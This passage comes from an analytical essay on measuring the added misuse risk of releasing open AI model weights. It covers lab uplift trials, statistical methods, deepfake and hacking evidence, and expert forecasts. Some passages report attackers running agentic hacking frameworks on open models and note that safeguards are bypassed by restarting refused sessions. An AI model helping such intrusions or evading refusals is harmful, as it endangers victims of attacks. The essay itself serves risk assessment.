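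The same analysis estimates a ratio of 1.32 for finishing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, even though fewer people with models finished them. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, so the analysis attributes much of this shortfall to chance, which raises the estimate above 1.

That interpretation is sensible, but it is weaker evidence than a planned test would be, because Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing the data. They reduced the risk of bias by comparing four versions of the analysis, choosing the one that best predicted data not used to fit it, and reporting that the others gave similar overall figures.

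The 1.42 figure also cannot apply to every task. On the warm-up, 78% of people succeeded with web search, and 1.42 times that is more than 100%. The figure is an average over tasks of varying difficulty, so multiplying it by the success rate for a particular dangerous procedure would give a false sense of precision.

### Progress through the steps

In the main result, a person who fails at the last step of a procedure counts as a failure, just like one who never starts. Hong and colleagues therefore split four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. People with models were ahead at every step except the last one of the second core task. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

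A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so an early lead carries through to later steps. If models mainly get more people to start, the arm with models could lead at nearly every step without being any better at the difficult ones.

There is also some evidence that models saved time. On the first core task, people with models succeeded about six days earlier on average, and those who succeeded took a median of three attempts instead of four. The researchers found no clear difference in speed on the other core tasks.

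Participants in an eight-week trial who get further than others but don't finish still count as failures. The same extra progress might determine whether someone with a year to spare gives up or succeeds. The trial doesn't measure how many of the participants who were ahead when it ended would have finished with a few more months.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

When the trial came out, some readers took it as proof that tacit knowledge protects us, and others replied that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tested both explanations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* in November 2026. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

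They concentrated on the second core task, in which participants had to choose the right starting materials and a suitable method before doing any work by hand. They could make these choices entirely at a computer. According to the original coding, 60 of the 77 participants with models requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, so the hands-on work seemed to be the obstacle.

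The notebooks, however, show that many people had requested several options at once, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded each person by what that person did in their last attempt.

| People in the arm with models | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials with the wrong method | 4 |
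| Had a workable approach but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |
| Total | 77 |

Of the 29 people with a workable approach, 12 succeeded, or 41%. Under the original coding, the success rate was 12 out of 56, or 21%. Of the 44 people who failed, 27 had an approach that could never have worked.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which agrees with what Hong and colleagues had noticed in the transcripts. People with models requested their first materials sooner than people with web search, but they weren't clearly quicker to request the correct ones; a novice can act sooner on a confident wrong answer and still fail.

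The 41% is probably an upper limit on hands-on success, because people who chose a workable approach may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If all 60 had started with a workable approach and 41% of them had still succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the arm, compared with 18% of those who had only web search. The effect on the full sequence would have been smaller, since fewer than one in five people got through the third core task.

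These counts show where members of the arm with models failed. They cover only that arm, so they don't show whether people with web search chose any better.

The comparison with newer models matters more for future releases. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly written questions much worse. They expect that a trial with more advanced models could show greater uplift. The comparison is evidence about the quality of the advice, not people's success with it, but bad advice was a large part of the problem on the second core task. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

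The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey were more cautious. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of people with access to models would finish the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They had not seen the reanalysis, so there is some reason to think their forecasts are too low.

### How strong a barrier tacit knowledge is

The first core task depends on tacit knowledge that students normally learn by working beside someone experienced. Lacking this knowledge slowed the novices down, but more than half still completed the task with web search alone. Videos may be part of the reason, since both arms found YouTube especially helpful and a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

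A smaller study gives a similar impression. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and the rest with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to improve their results. The pilot is therefore better evidence of what novices can do than of whether Claude helps them.

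*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that used a harder, three-day procedure. Ten employees with no laboratory experience took part. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. One person in the internet-only group and three in the model group completed all three days on the first attempt. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

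After a second attempt, three people in the internet group and four in the model group had completed every stage. The researchers counted a success only if the final sample passed a test, and one person's sample in each group failed. By that criterion, two people succeeded with the internet and three with the model.

The Los Alamos researchers also helped participants who got stuck. This probably made the groups more alike, and neither success rate shows what people could do without that help. The researchers concluded that studies like theirs should put description ahead of statistical tests, since people differ too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. Their observations were useful. In early sessions, for instance, a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. But a developer can't use a list of such incidents to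 estimate how many more people would succeed with a model's help. The Active Site data allowed both description and estimation, because the researchers had kept the conversations and notebooks from a large randomised trial.

Britain's AI Security Institute has also run laboratory studies. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes its conclusion that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to AI. That finding doesn't measure uplift without a comparison group's success rate, since over half of Active Site's novices succeeded at one supposedly hard task without AI.

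The institute's report rates the best models as up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. A novice can benefit from this only if they notice that something has gone wrong and describe it well. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used the models more were not clearly more successful at the first core task. Scores on a test of reasoning with shapes and patterns were a better predictor of success in both arms of the trial.

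Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with a model became less convinced that it helped.

Tacit knowledge therefore looks like a real obstacle, but it varies widely between tasks, and some novices overcome it in a few weeks. It gives a developer little assurance about a model that gives better instructions than 2025 models did.

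### From the trial to an open base release

No participant used open weights. The arm with models is the closest to an open release, because the hosts' classifiers were off and nobody could lose their account for what they asked. However, it resembles a base model that someone has already trained to follow instructions and given a chat interface, rather than the raw files. The web-only arm represents people who would otherwise use no AI, a group that shrinks every year.

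The trial doesn't compare the new base model with the best open model that people already have. It also doesn't compare the base model with a tuned version, which matters if the developer plans to publish both. Anyone who uses the trial's ratios to estimate the effect of a base release has to allow for several differences, some of which would raise the estimate and others lower it.

| Feature of the trial | Likely error for a base release today | Reason |
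|---|---|---|
| The baseline was web search alone | Too high | Existing open models already provide much of any benefit |
| Participants had finished chat products | Too high | A raw base model is harder to use, though adapted copies narrow the gap |
| The models dated from mid-2025 | Too low | Newer models make fewer mistakes |
| The tasks were harmless | Too low, compared with hosted models | Hosted models might refuse the real task, and a base model would not |
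| People had four hours of AI training and eight weeks of work | Too low | Published weights stay available while users improve |
| The laboratory was ready to use | Unclear | Models might help people obtain equipment, or the difficulty of obtaining it might stop them anyway |
| All participants were novices | Unclear | Trained people can spot bad advice but need less help |

The age of the models is a problem because a base model worth publishing now may be better than anything the participants used. In the summer of 2025, hosted models were ahead of open ones, so the trial would have overstated what an open release could do then. But by June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2, which came out after the trial ended.

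The choice of baseline probably matters most. Suppose the pooled ratio of 1.42 held for a new open model, and existing open models already gave a ratio of 1.35 (an invented figure). The success rate would rise from 6.6% with web search to 8.9% with the existing models and 9.4% with the new one. The release would then add only about half a percentage point, a ratio of 1.05. A trial of the usual design would need around 60,000 people in each arm to detect that difference.

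But the new model could add more than the pooled ratio suggests. If existing open models still made the mistakes that misled people on the second core task and the new one did not, most of the benefit over web search would come from the new release. Testers could check this cheaply before a trial by putting the participants' original questions to the existing models and the new one, and counting how often each recommended a workable approach. They should keep the badly written questions, because novices ask questions that way.

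Adding an arm with an existing open model would have cost relatively little. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, but that most of the costs are fixed and giving participants another model is straightforward.

Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, rather than for every release, to check whether cheaper tests are still a good guide. Developers launched four new leading models during the Active Site trial alone. He limits the proposal to releases that a company can reverse, at least in part. If a trial finds a problem with a hosted model three months after launch, the company can strengthen its safeguards, and the extra risk in the meantime may be tolerable. A developer that has published base weights can't do that, so it would need the results before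 the release.

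## Evidence from misuse after models were released

A trial measures success among volunteers, so it can't show how many people will commit a crime once the weights are public. Police reports and security companies' records can help answer that, but only after the release. To estimate what would have happened without the release, analysts use figures from an earlier period or from a group that the release affected less.

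### Interrupted time series

In an interrupted time series analysis, the analyst fits a trend to the months before an event, extends it past the event, and treats the gap between the extended trend and the actual figures as the event's effect.

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) provides real data to try this on, counting the software flaws added each month to CVE, the main public register. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that could find such flaws by itself. A straight line fitted to the twelve months through March predicts about 5,030 new records in April. The register gained 5,650, an excess of about 620. But people had been using the model to find flaws before the announcement, which may have raised the March figure too. A line fitted to the twelve months through February predicts 4,470 records for April, which nearly doubles the excess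 to 1,180.

By October the choice of line hardly matters, because the register gained 17,004 records, while the two lines predict about 5,780 and 4,810. Something clearly changed, but the series can't identify the cause. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April and a version for cybersecurity on 7 May, so the later excess could come from any of these models or from something else in the same months. The excess is also a poor measure of misuse because it consists of discoveries, many of them by defenders.

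The assumption that the old trend would have continued without the release is the one most likely to fail. It is most believable when an event is isolated and has an immediate effect. Open-weight releases are rarely isolated, and people may take months to build useful software around them.

### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group, whose change over the same period stands in for what would have happened anyway:

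Effect = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀),

where T is the amount of misuse in the group exposed to the release, C is the amount in the comparison group, and 0 and 1 mean before and after. In this invented example, an open model can help with online fraud but not with stealing bank cards from people's pockets.

| Crimes per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online fraud | 200 | 290 | 90 |
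| Card theft | 150 | 180 | 30 |

The estimated effect is 90 − 30 = 60 frauds a month. Unlike a single time series, this method would cancel out the effect of an economic downturn that raised both crimes equally.

The estimate depends on parallel trends, the assumption that online fraud would also have risen by 30 without the release. This assumption is the most likely to be wrong, because hosted models keep improving and they help online fraudsters but not pickpockets. If those improvements would have added another 20 online frauds, the release added only 40, not 60. Similar trends before the release make the assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

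Even with perfect data, the analyst has to decide whether "parallel" means rising by the same number or by the same percentage. Card theft rose by 20%. If online fraud would also have risen by 20% without the release, it would have reached 240, and the effect would be 50.

The comparison group must also be unaffected by the release. If criminals replace ten card thefts a month with ten online frauds, the total number of crimes stays the same, but the formula gives 20 extra frauds because online fraud rises by ten while card theft falls by ten.

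A worldwide release leaves no unaffected group for comparison, because the files can be copied across borders. Analysts can still compare groups that differ in how much the model could help, such as frauds in languages it writes well and frauds in languages it writes badly. But this measures only the difference between the effects on the two groups. If the release adds 30 frauds a month in the first set of languages and 10 in the second, the estimate is 20, although the release added 40. If it added the same number in both, the estimate would be zero.

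### Staggered releases

When groups are exposed at different times, those not yet exposed can serve as the comparison. Suppose a model good enough for fraud in language A comes out on 1 January, and one good enough for language B comes out on 1 July. Without these models, there would be 100 frauds a month in each language. After each release, the monthly total in that language rises by 10 each month as people learn to use the model.

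| Frauds per month | Start of January | End of June | End of December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 100 | 160 | 220 |
| Language B | 100 | 100 | 160 |

From January to June, B is a sound comparison for A, and the estimate for A is 60 − 0 = 60, which is correct. From July to December, an analyst who uses A as the comparison for B gets 60 − 60 = 0, although the second release also added 60. This estimate is wrong because the effect of the first release was still growing and raised A by 60 over the same months.

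Older statistical software often averaged both kinds of comparison without warning the user. Newer methods compare only against groups that have not yet been exposed. With open weights, these groups soon run out, because people can adapt a published model to another language or task without waiting for its developer.

### Incidents with an unknown model

All these methods need a reliable count of misuse, and preferably a record of which model people used. When someone runs a model on a private computer, no provider has a log of it. Investigators can sometimes recognise attackers by their tools. However, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to analysts, hackers increasingly build new software for each target, which makes them harder to identify.

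Missing logs also bias the public record of incidents. Suppose open and hosted models each contribute to 50 crimes. With the help of providers' records, investigators identify the model in 40% of the crimes involving hosted models, but in only 10% of those involving open ones. The public then hears of 20 crimes involving hosted models and 5 involving open ones, so open models seem to contribute to a fifth of the crimes when their true share is half.

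Changes in reporting can look like changes in misuse or in the number of flaws. In February 2024 the organisation behind the Linux operating system gained the right to issue its own CVE records, and it then filed thousands for bug fixes. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* attributes part of the 2026 rise to organisations that expanded their cataloguing and added old flaws. Counting rules also affect the measured growth. Google's researchers found that monthly disclosures slightly more than doubled between January and August 2026, while in Epoch AI's data they nearly tripled.

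Incident counts can also stop rising when investigators run out of time. Kobie (1 December 2026) reported in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some firms blamed AI for a rise in attacks they could not keep up with, although others disagreed. A count based on the cases these firms accepted would miss attacks on the clients they turned away.

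### Sexual imagery

Sexual images made without consent are the clearest case of harm from open weights. The model's output is itself harmful, so analysts don't have to guess whether someone later acted on it. The images often show signs of how they were made, and many of the customised models used to make them are on public websites where researchers can count them.

The baseline was also low. Before the image model Stable Diffusion became freely available in August 2022, making a realistic fake took skill with editing software or a face-swapping program, and the best-known hosted image generator blocked sexual content. Once people had the weights, they could switch off the safety filter and train the model further on photographs of a particular person.

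Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt, in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), found nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable models customised to depict identifiable people. Of these models, 96% depicted women, and users had downloaded them all almost 15 million times in total since late 2022. The figures do not measure the number of victims, because not every download led to a sexual image and one user could make thousands. They do show large-scale use of customised models, which depend on open weights.

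In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, examined a dark-web forum where users had posted over 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Analysts assessed about 11,000 and judged nearly 3,000 illegal under British law. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed and make images offline without detection. It later counted 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Better searching may explain part of this 260-fold increase, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

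Some other counts are much less reliable. The US clearing house for reports of child abuse material received about 67,000 connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. The vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse material while screening data for training AI. Those reports reflect Amazon's screening and don't indicate how many new images offenders made.

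The later figures also include images from hosted models. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the hosted chatbot Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. A hosted model with weak safeguards can therefore cause similar harm to one with released weights, though its owner can fix or withdraw it.

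Kapoor and colleagues had already judged the marginal risk in this field to be considerable, and the later counts support that judgment for open image models as a group, compared with a world without any. Releasing one more open image model today would add much less risk, because the older files are still in circulation, unless the new model could do something they can't, such as make convincing video on a home computer.

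### Hacking in the autumn of 2026

In hacking, the model's output is only one step towards the harm, and criminals were breaking into computers long before AI. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, in which three officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using agentic frameworks, programs that let a model carry out a series of steps by itself, that were designed to test a company's defences. They combined these frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to hosted ones. The damage ranged from outages to full break-ins.

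Estimates of misuse made soon after a release can be too low because a rise in attacks may not be noticed until later. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still had not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September.

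The NCSC gave no number of attacks and did not say how many involved open models. Even that count would not show how many attacks open weights caused. For example, 100 extra attacks might include 60 with open models and 40 with resold access. If everyone who used an open model would otherwise have bought resold access and done equally well, open weights caused none of the attacks. If half would have done so, open weights caused 30, and if nobody would have, they caused 60. The published evidence is consistent with open weights having caused anything from almost none of the rise to most of it.

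The share due to any recent release is probably smaller. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI, told a conference that many attackers use older open models. These models' safeguards are easy to overcome, and an attacker who gets a refusal can start a new session. If older models work well enough, a new model adds attacks only where it can do something they can't. Loui's account also gives little reason to think these attackers need base models, since refusals from tuned models hardly slow them down.

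The frameworks may have mattered as much as the models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC named six frameworks, with Artex getting the most attention. If an attack needs both a framework and a model, removing either would have prevented it, so an analyst could truthfully attribute the whole attack to either one. A rise from September could follow from the release of open models, since GLM-5.2 came out in June and Moonshot AI planned to publish Kimi K3's weights in the summer, but it could also follow from the spread of a new framework.

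According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacks. The tools were faster, more thorough and cheap to run at scale. In one case that Loui described, an attacker told a model to get into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, without explaining how, and the model found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. If cheap models mainly let attackers try more targets, the number of attacks can rise even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. A trial that gives everyone the same target would not detect this increase.

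Investigators could narrow the range by recording which model and framework they find on each seized server. Shutting down a reseller would also test how well open models replace the service it sold. If its customers kept attacking at the same rate with open models, the two would be close substitutes. If their attacks fell sharply, open models would be a poorer replacement than the NCSC's wording suggests.

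### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

The best public data on hacking cover software flaws rather than attacks. Three organisations compared the number of recorded flaws with the number that attackers are known to have exploited.

| Count | Comparison | Rise in recorded flaws | Rise in exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | 45% | 10% |
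| Cisco Talos | One year with the previous year | 105% | 37% |
| Google | First eight months of 2026 with all of 2025 | Monthly total doubled from January to August | 67% per month |

The first row comes from *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws. The second row comes from *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) and uses the US government's list of exploited flaws. The third row comes from *Google* (Greig, 2026), which reports 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. All three counts show discovery growing faster than exploitation.

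VulnCheck found 495 exploited flaws in the first half of the year, or 1.4% of those recorded, down from 2.7% in late 2023. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, almost the same as in earlier years. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3%, so these were no more likely than others to be exploited. VulnCheck concluded that AI had a real but modest effect, but warned that evidence of exploitation often appears months late.

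By mid-November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 recorded flaws and 1,363 exploited ones, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). If the June and November counts of exploited flaws follow the same rules, VulnCheck added 868 in the four and a half months after June, and its average monthly additions more than doubled, from about 83 to over 190. The exploited share was still about 1.4% because the total number of recorded flaws had also grown quickly.

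That doubling fits the NCSC's account but doesn't confirm it. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, exploited flaws are dated by when a catalogue listed them, which can be long after the first attack. More complete records alone can raise the count, by adding flaws that attackers may already have been using. The count also includes each flaw only once, whether it was used against one victim or ten thousand. If attackers used cheap models to exploit old, well-known flaws against many more companies, as the NCSC describes, the number of victims could rise sharply while the number of newly exploited flaws stayed the same.

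None of these figures separates open models from hosted ones, so they can show whether hacking is getting worse but not how much open weights contribute.

### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

No publicly known mass-casualty attack has depended on an open-weight language model. The rule of three shows how much reassurance a clean record provides. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

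p = 3/n.

If an event never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. For example, if 300 people try something and nobody succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%.

For catastrophes, each month could count as a trial. Meta's LLaMA weights spread widely in March 2023, and 45 months without a catastrophe since then give an upper bound of 3/45, or about 6.7% a month. At that rate, the world would suffer a catastrophe about every 15 months. The record is evidence against the highest forecasts, since at a risk of 10% a month, the chance of no catastrophe in that time would have been less than 1%. At 2% a month, the chance would have been 40%, so the record is almost no evidence against a risk that size.

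The calculation assumes that the risk was the same every month, but the models of 2023 were much weaker than those of 2026. Experience with models as capable as GLM-5.2 covers only about six months. The rule is rough for such small numbers, and the exact upper bound on the risk is 39% a month. The clean record of older models is weak evidence about the risk of releasing a much more capable one.

The rule also assumes that someone would notice both the event and the model's part in it. A catastrophe would be hard to miss, but investigators might miss the model's role if the attacker had used it at home and deleted it. If they would recognise that role only half the time, the 45 months count as 22.5, and the upper bound doubles to about 13% a month.

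Counting attempts instead of months would show how likely a determined attacker is to succeed. If a thousand serious attempts had all failed, the upper bound on the chance of success would be 0.3% per attempt. With only ten failed attempts, it would be about 26%. Nobody knows how many people have seriously tried to cause a catastrophe with an open model. If almost nobody has, the absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence that an attempt would fail.

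## From better task performance to expected harm

Even a perfect trial would supply only one of the three numbers that an estimate of harm requires. An analyst also has to know how many people try and how much damage each success does. The usual calculation multiplies the three numbers for each type of actor, adds up the results, and compares the totals with and without the release:

Marginal risk = Σₖ [Nₖ(1) × pₖ(1) × hₖ(1) − Nₖ(0) × pₖ(0) × hₖ(0)].

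Here k is a type of actor, such as beginners working alone or organised criminal groups. Nₖ is the number of attempts actors of that type make in a year, pₖ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and hₖ is the average harm per success, in dollars or deaths. As before, (1) means with the release and (0) means without it.

| Term | Evidence that can inform it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, N | Police records, past plots, interviews with specialists | Failed and abandoned attempts rarely become public |
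| Chance of success, p | Trials, test scores, expert ratings of plans | Trials use harmless tasks and mostly novices |
| Harm per success, h | Reported losses, past disasters | The worst events are too rare to average |

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks built on a similar formula. Data were hard to find even for attacks without AI, because attackers reveal little about their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. The gap between recorded and intended attacks can be large. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) reports that public records show about one US incident involving the poison ricin every three years, while some specialists felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend one.

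### Ten attempts a year

Suppose people attempt some attack ten times a year, each time with a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 a year, or one every ten years on average. The Active Site laboratory trial found a pooled risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task. If that ratio applied to the whole attack, the expected number would rise to 0.142 a year, or about one extra success every 24 years. At the ends of the ratio's interval, 0.74 and 2.62, the expected number would be 0.074 and 0.262, so using the model might mean 0.026 fewer successes a year or 0.162 more.

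This range reflects uncertainty about the ratio alone. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 1 to 100, the central estimate of the increase runs from 0.0042 to 0.42 successes a year, a hundredfold range that no trial can narrow.

The ratio also compares hosted models to web search, so the gain over existing open models could be much smaller. But ten extra attempts a year by new entrants would double the total to 0.284.

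### Multiplying the steps

The same trial gives little support for multiplying a model's effects across the several steps that an attack usually has. Three independent steps with a ratio of 1.42 each would give 1.42³ = 2.86, which would raise expected successes from 0.10 to 0.286 a year. For the trial's whole sequence of three core tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.32 and observed a ratio of 0.79. With a ratio of 1.32, the model would add 0.032 successes a year instead of 0.186.

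Multiplying results across steps gives the wrong answer because the same people tend to succeed at every step. In the web-search arm, 55%, 18% and 12% of participants completed the three tasks. If success at each task were independent, about 1.2% would have completed all three, but 6.6% did. In an extreme case, the same 20% of people pass both steps of a two-step project. If a model raises that share to 28%, the success rate for the whole project rises by a factor of 1.4, not the 1.96 obtained by multiplying the gains at each step.

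The correct calculation uses conditional probabilities:

P(all three) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two).

An analyst therefore needs to know how much the model helps with the second step among people who have passed the first. These people may need less help than average because they are more able, or they may gain more because they can tell good advice from bad.

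Murray and colleagues asked experts for the chance of each step given success at the one before. This avoids assuming that the steps are independent, but errors still compound when the estimates are multiplied. If experts rate each of ten steps 10% too high, the estimate for the whole attack is about 2.6 times too high. Gupta and colleagues collected ratings of whole plans, which avoids the multiplication but gives less information about which steps the model helps with.

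The conditional probability of passing a step also limits how much a model can raise overall success by improving that step. If people already pass a step 80% of the time, even a perfect model can raise overall success by at most a quarter, whereas a step they pass 1% of the time leaves room for a hundredfold increase. To save effort, Murray and colleagues did not ask experts about steps with a success rate of at least 85%, where a model could raise overall success by at most 18%.

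### Novices and specialists

The formula treats each type of actor separately because a single average can hide which actors cause the harm. In this invented example, a release triples novices' success rate but barely helps specialists.

| Actors | Attempts a year | Success rate without and with the release | Extra successes | Harm per success | Extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 | 0.1% and 0.3% | 0.2 | $1 million | $0.2 million |
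| Specialists | 5 | 20% and 22% | 0.1 | $10 million | $1 million |

Specialists account for five-sixths of the extra harm, although their risk ratio is only 1.1. A trial with only novices would measure their risk ratio of 3 but miss most of the extra harm.

Righetti's model covers only the threat of a person acting alone who makes a known virus and causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. It multiplies the number of people with a given education and enough money by the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past the practical obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance of an epidemic.

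Righetti then imagines an AI system that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make the virus and also helps them plan. The annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%. Multiplying the central figures for each group gives roughly these shares of the risk:

| Group | Share without the AI system | Share with it |
|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 74% | 21% |
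| Science and engineering graduates | 19% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 6% | 18% |

The graduates overtake the specialists because there are about 20 million of them and only 150,000 specialists. The result also depends on Righetti's assumption that graduates and less educated people would be twice as likely to try once they knew that AI made success more likely. Without that assumption, which no trial with volunteers can test, the increase in risk would be little more than half as large.

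Changes in ability and motive multiply each other's effect on expected deaths. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share who try rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

Models from mid-2025 probably fell short of Righetti's scenario. The upper end of the laboratory trial's interval was a gain of 6.9 percentage points, below the 10 that the scenario requires, though the trial used a different procedure and lasted eight weeks rather than three months.

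### Rare events that dominate the total

Suppose 99 in 100 successful attacks each do $1 million of damage and the other does $1 billion. The average is about $11 million, and 91% of it comes from the $1 billion attacks. Someone who studied 50 attacks would have a 60% chance of seeing no $1 billion attacks and, if so, would estimate the average at $1 million.

The average death toll estimated for an epidemic also depends heavily on the largest ones. Righetti compared several estimates of how many people an epidemic of this kind would kill, and most of the averages fell between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowered the range to 0.4–1.1 million.

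The estimate of harm also depends on whether it uses the median or the mean. Righetti reports that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but these figures are the medians of the simulations. A decision based on expected harm should use the mean, which fully counts the worst cases. If the simulated results roughly follow a lognormal curve, as many of the inputs do, the means are about four times the medians. The increase would then be about 50,000 deaths a year, compared with 12,000 using the medians.

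Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to give estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, they used a language model playing five invented experts. The estimated risk rose with AI in seven of the nine scenarios but fell in two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the falls partly to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to hinder attackers and also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the upper tail and lowered the mean. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

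Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Their more durable finding is that no single factor of the four (attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage) drove the increase in every scenario. A study that measures only the chance of success will therefore miss much of the effect in some scenarios.

### What experts forecast

Researchers use forecasts where they lack data. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute,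 which ran the survey, found with SecureBio that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

Taken at face value, the two results imply that experts should have raised their forecasts to about 1.5%. A later survey suggests they did not. When Parry and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028, their median forecast was again 0.3%. The participants were different and may not have known about o3's result, but people seem to revise their forecasts less after a real test score than they predict they would.

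A conditional forecast also does not estimate a causal effect. A forecaster who imagines a world in which AI outperforms virologists may also imagine better biological tools and more publicity for bioterrorism, and the 1.5% forecast would then include the effects of all three.

In the survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if governments also required the most advanced models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks (ways round a model's refusals), and required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Of these forecasts, this one comes closest to estimating the effect of open weights, but it combines closed weights with two other measures. The drop of 0.85 percentage points could come almost entirely from DNA screening, which would work equally well against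 someone using an open model.

Parry and colleagues asked how the results of a future laboratory trial would change the forecasts. The median forecast of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory only about doubled the forecast. This may be because of other bottlenecks, or because the question also covered laboratory accidents, which don't depend on novices' skills. For example, if AI left the sources of 0.2% of the risk unchanged and multiplied the remaining 0.1% by five, the total would be 0.7%.

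The forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of the first forecasts ranging from 0.005% to 1%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning that the 2025 models had not significantly helped novices, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

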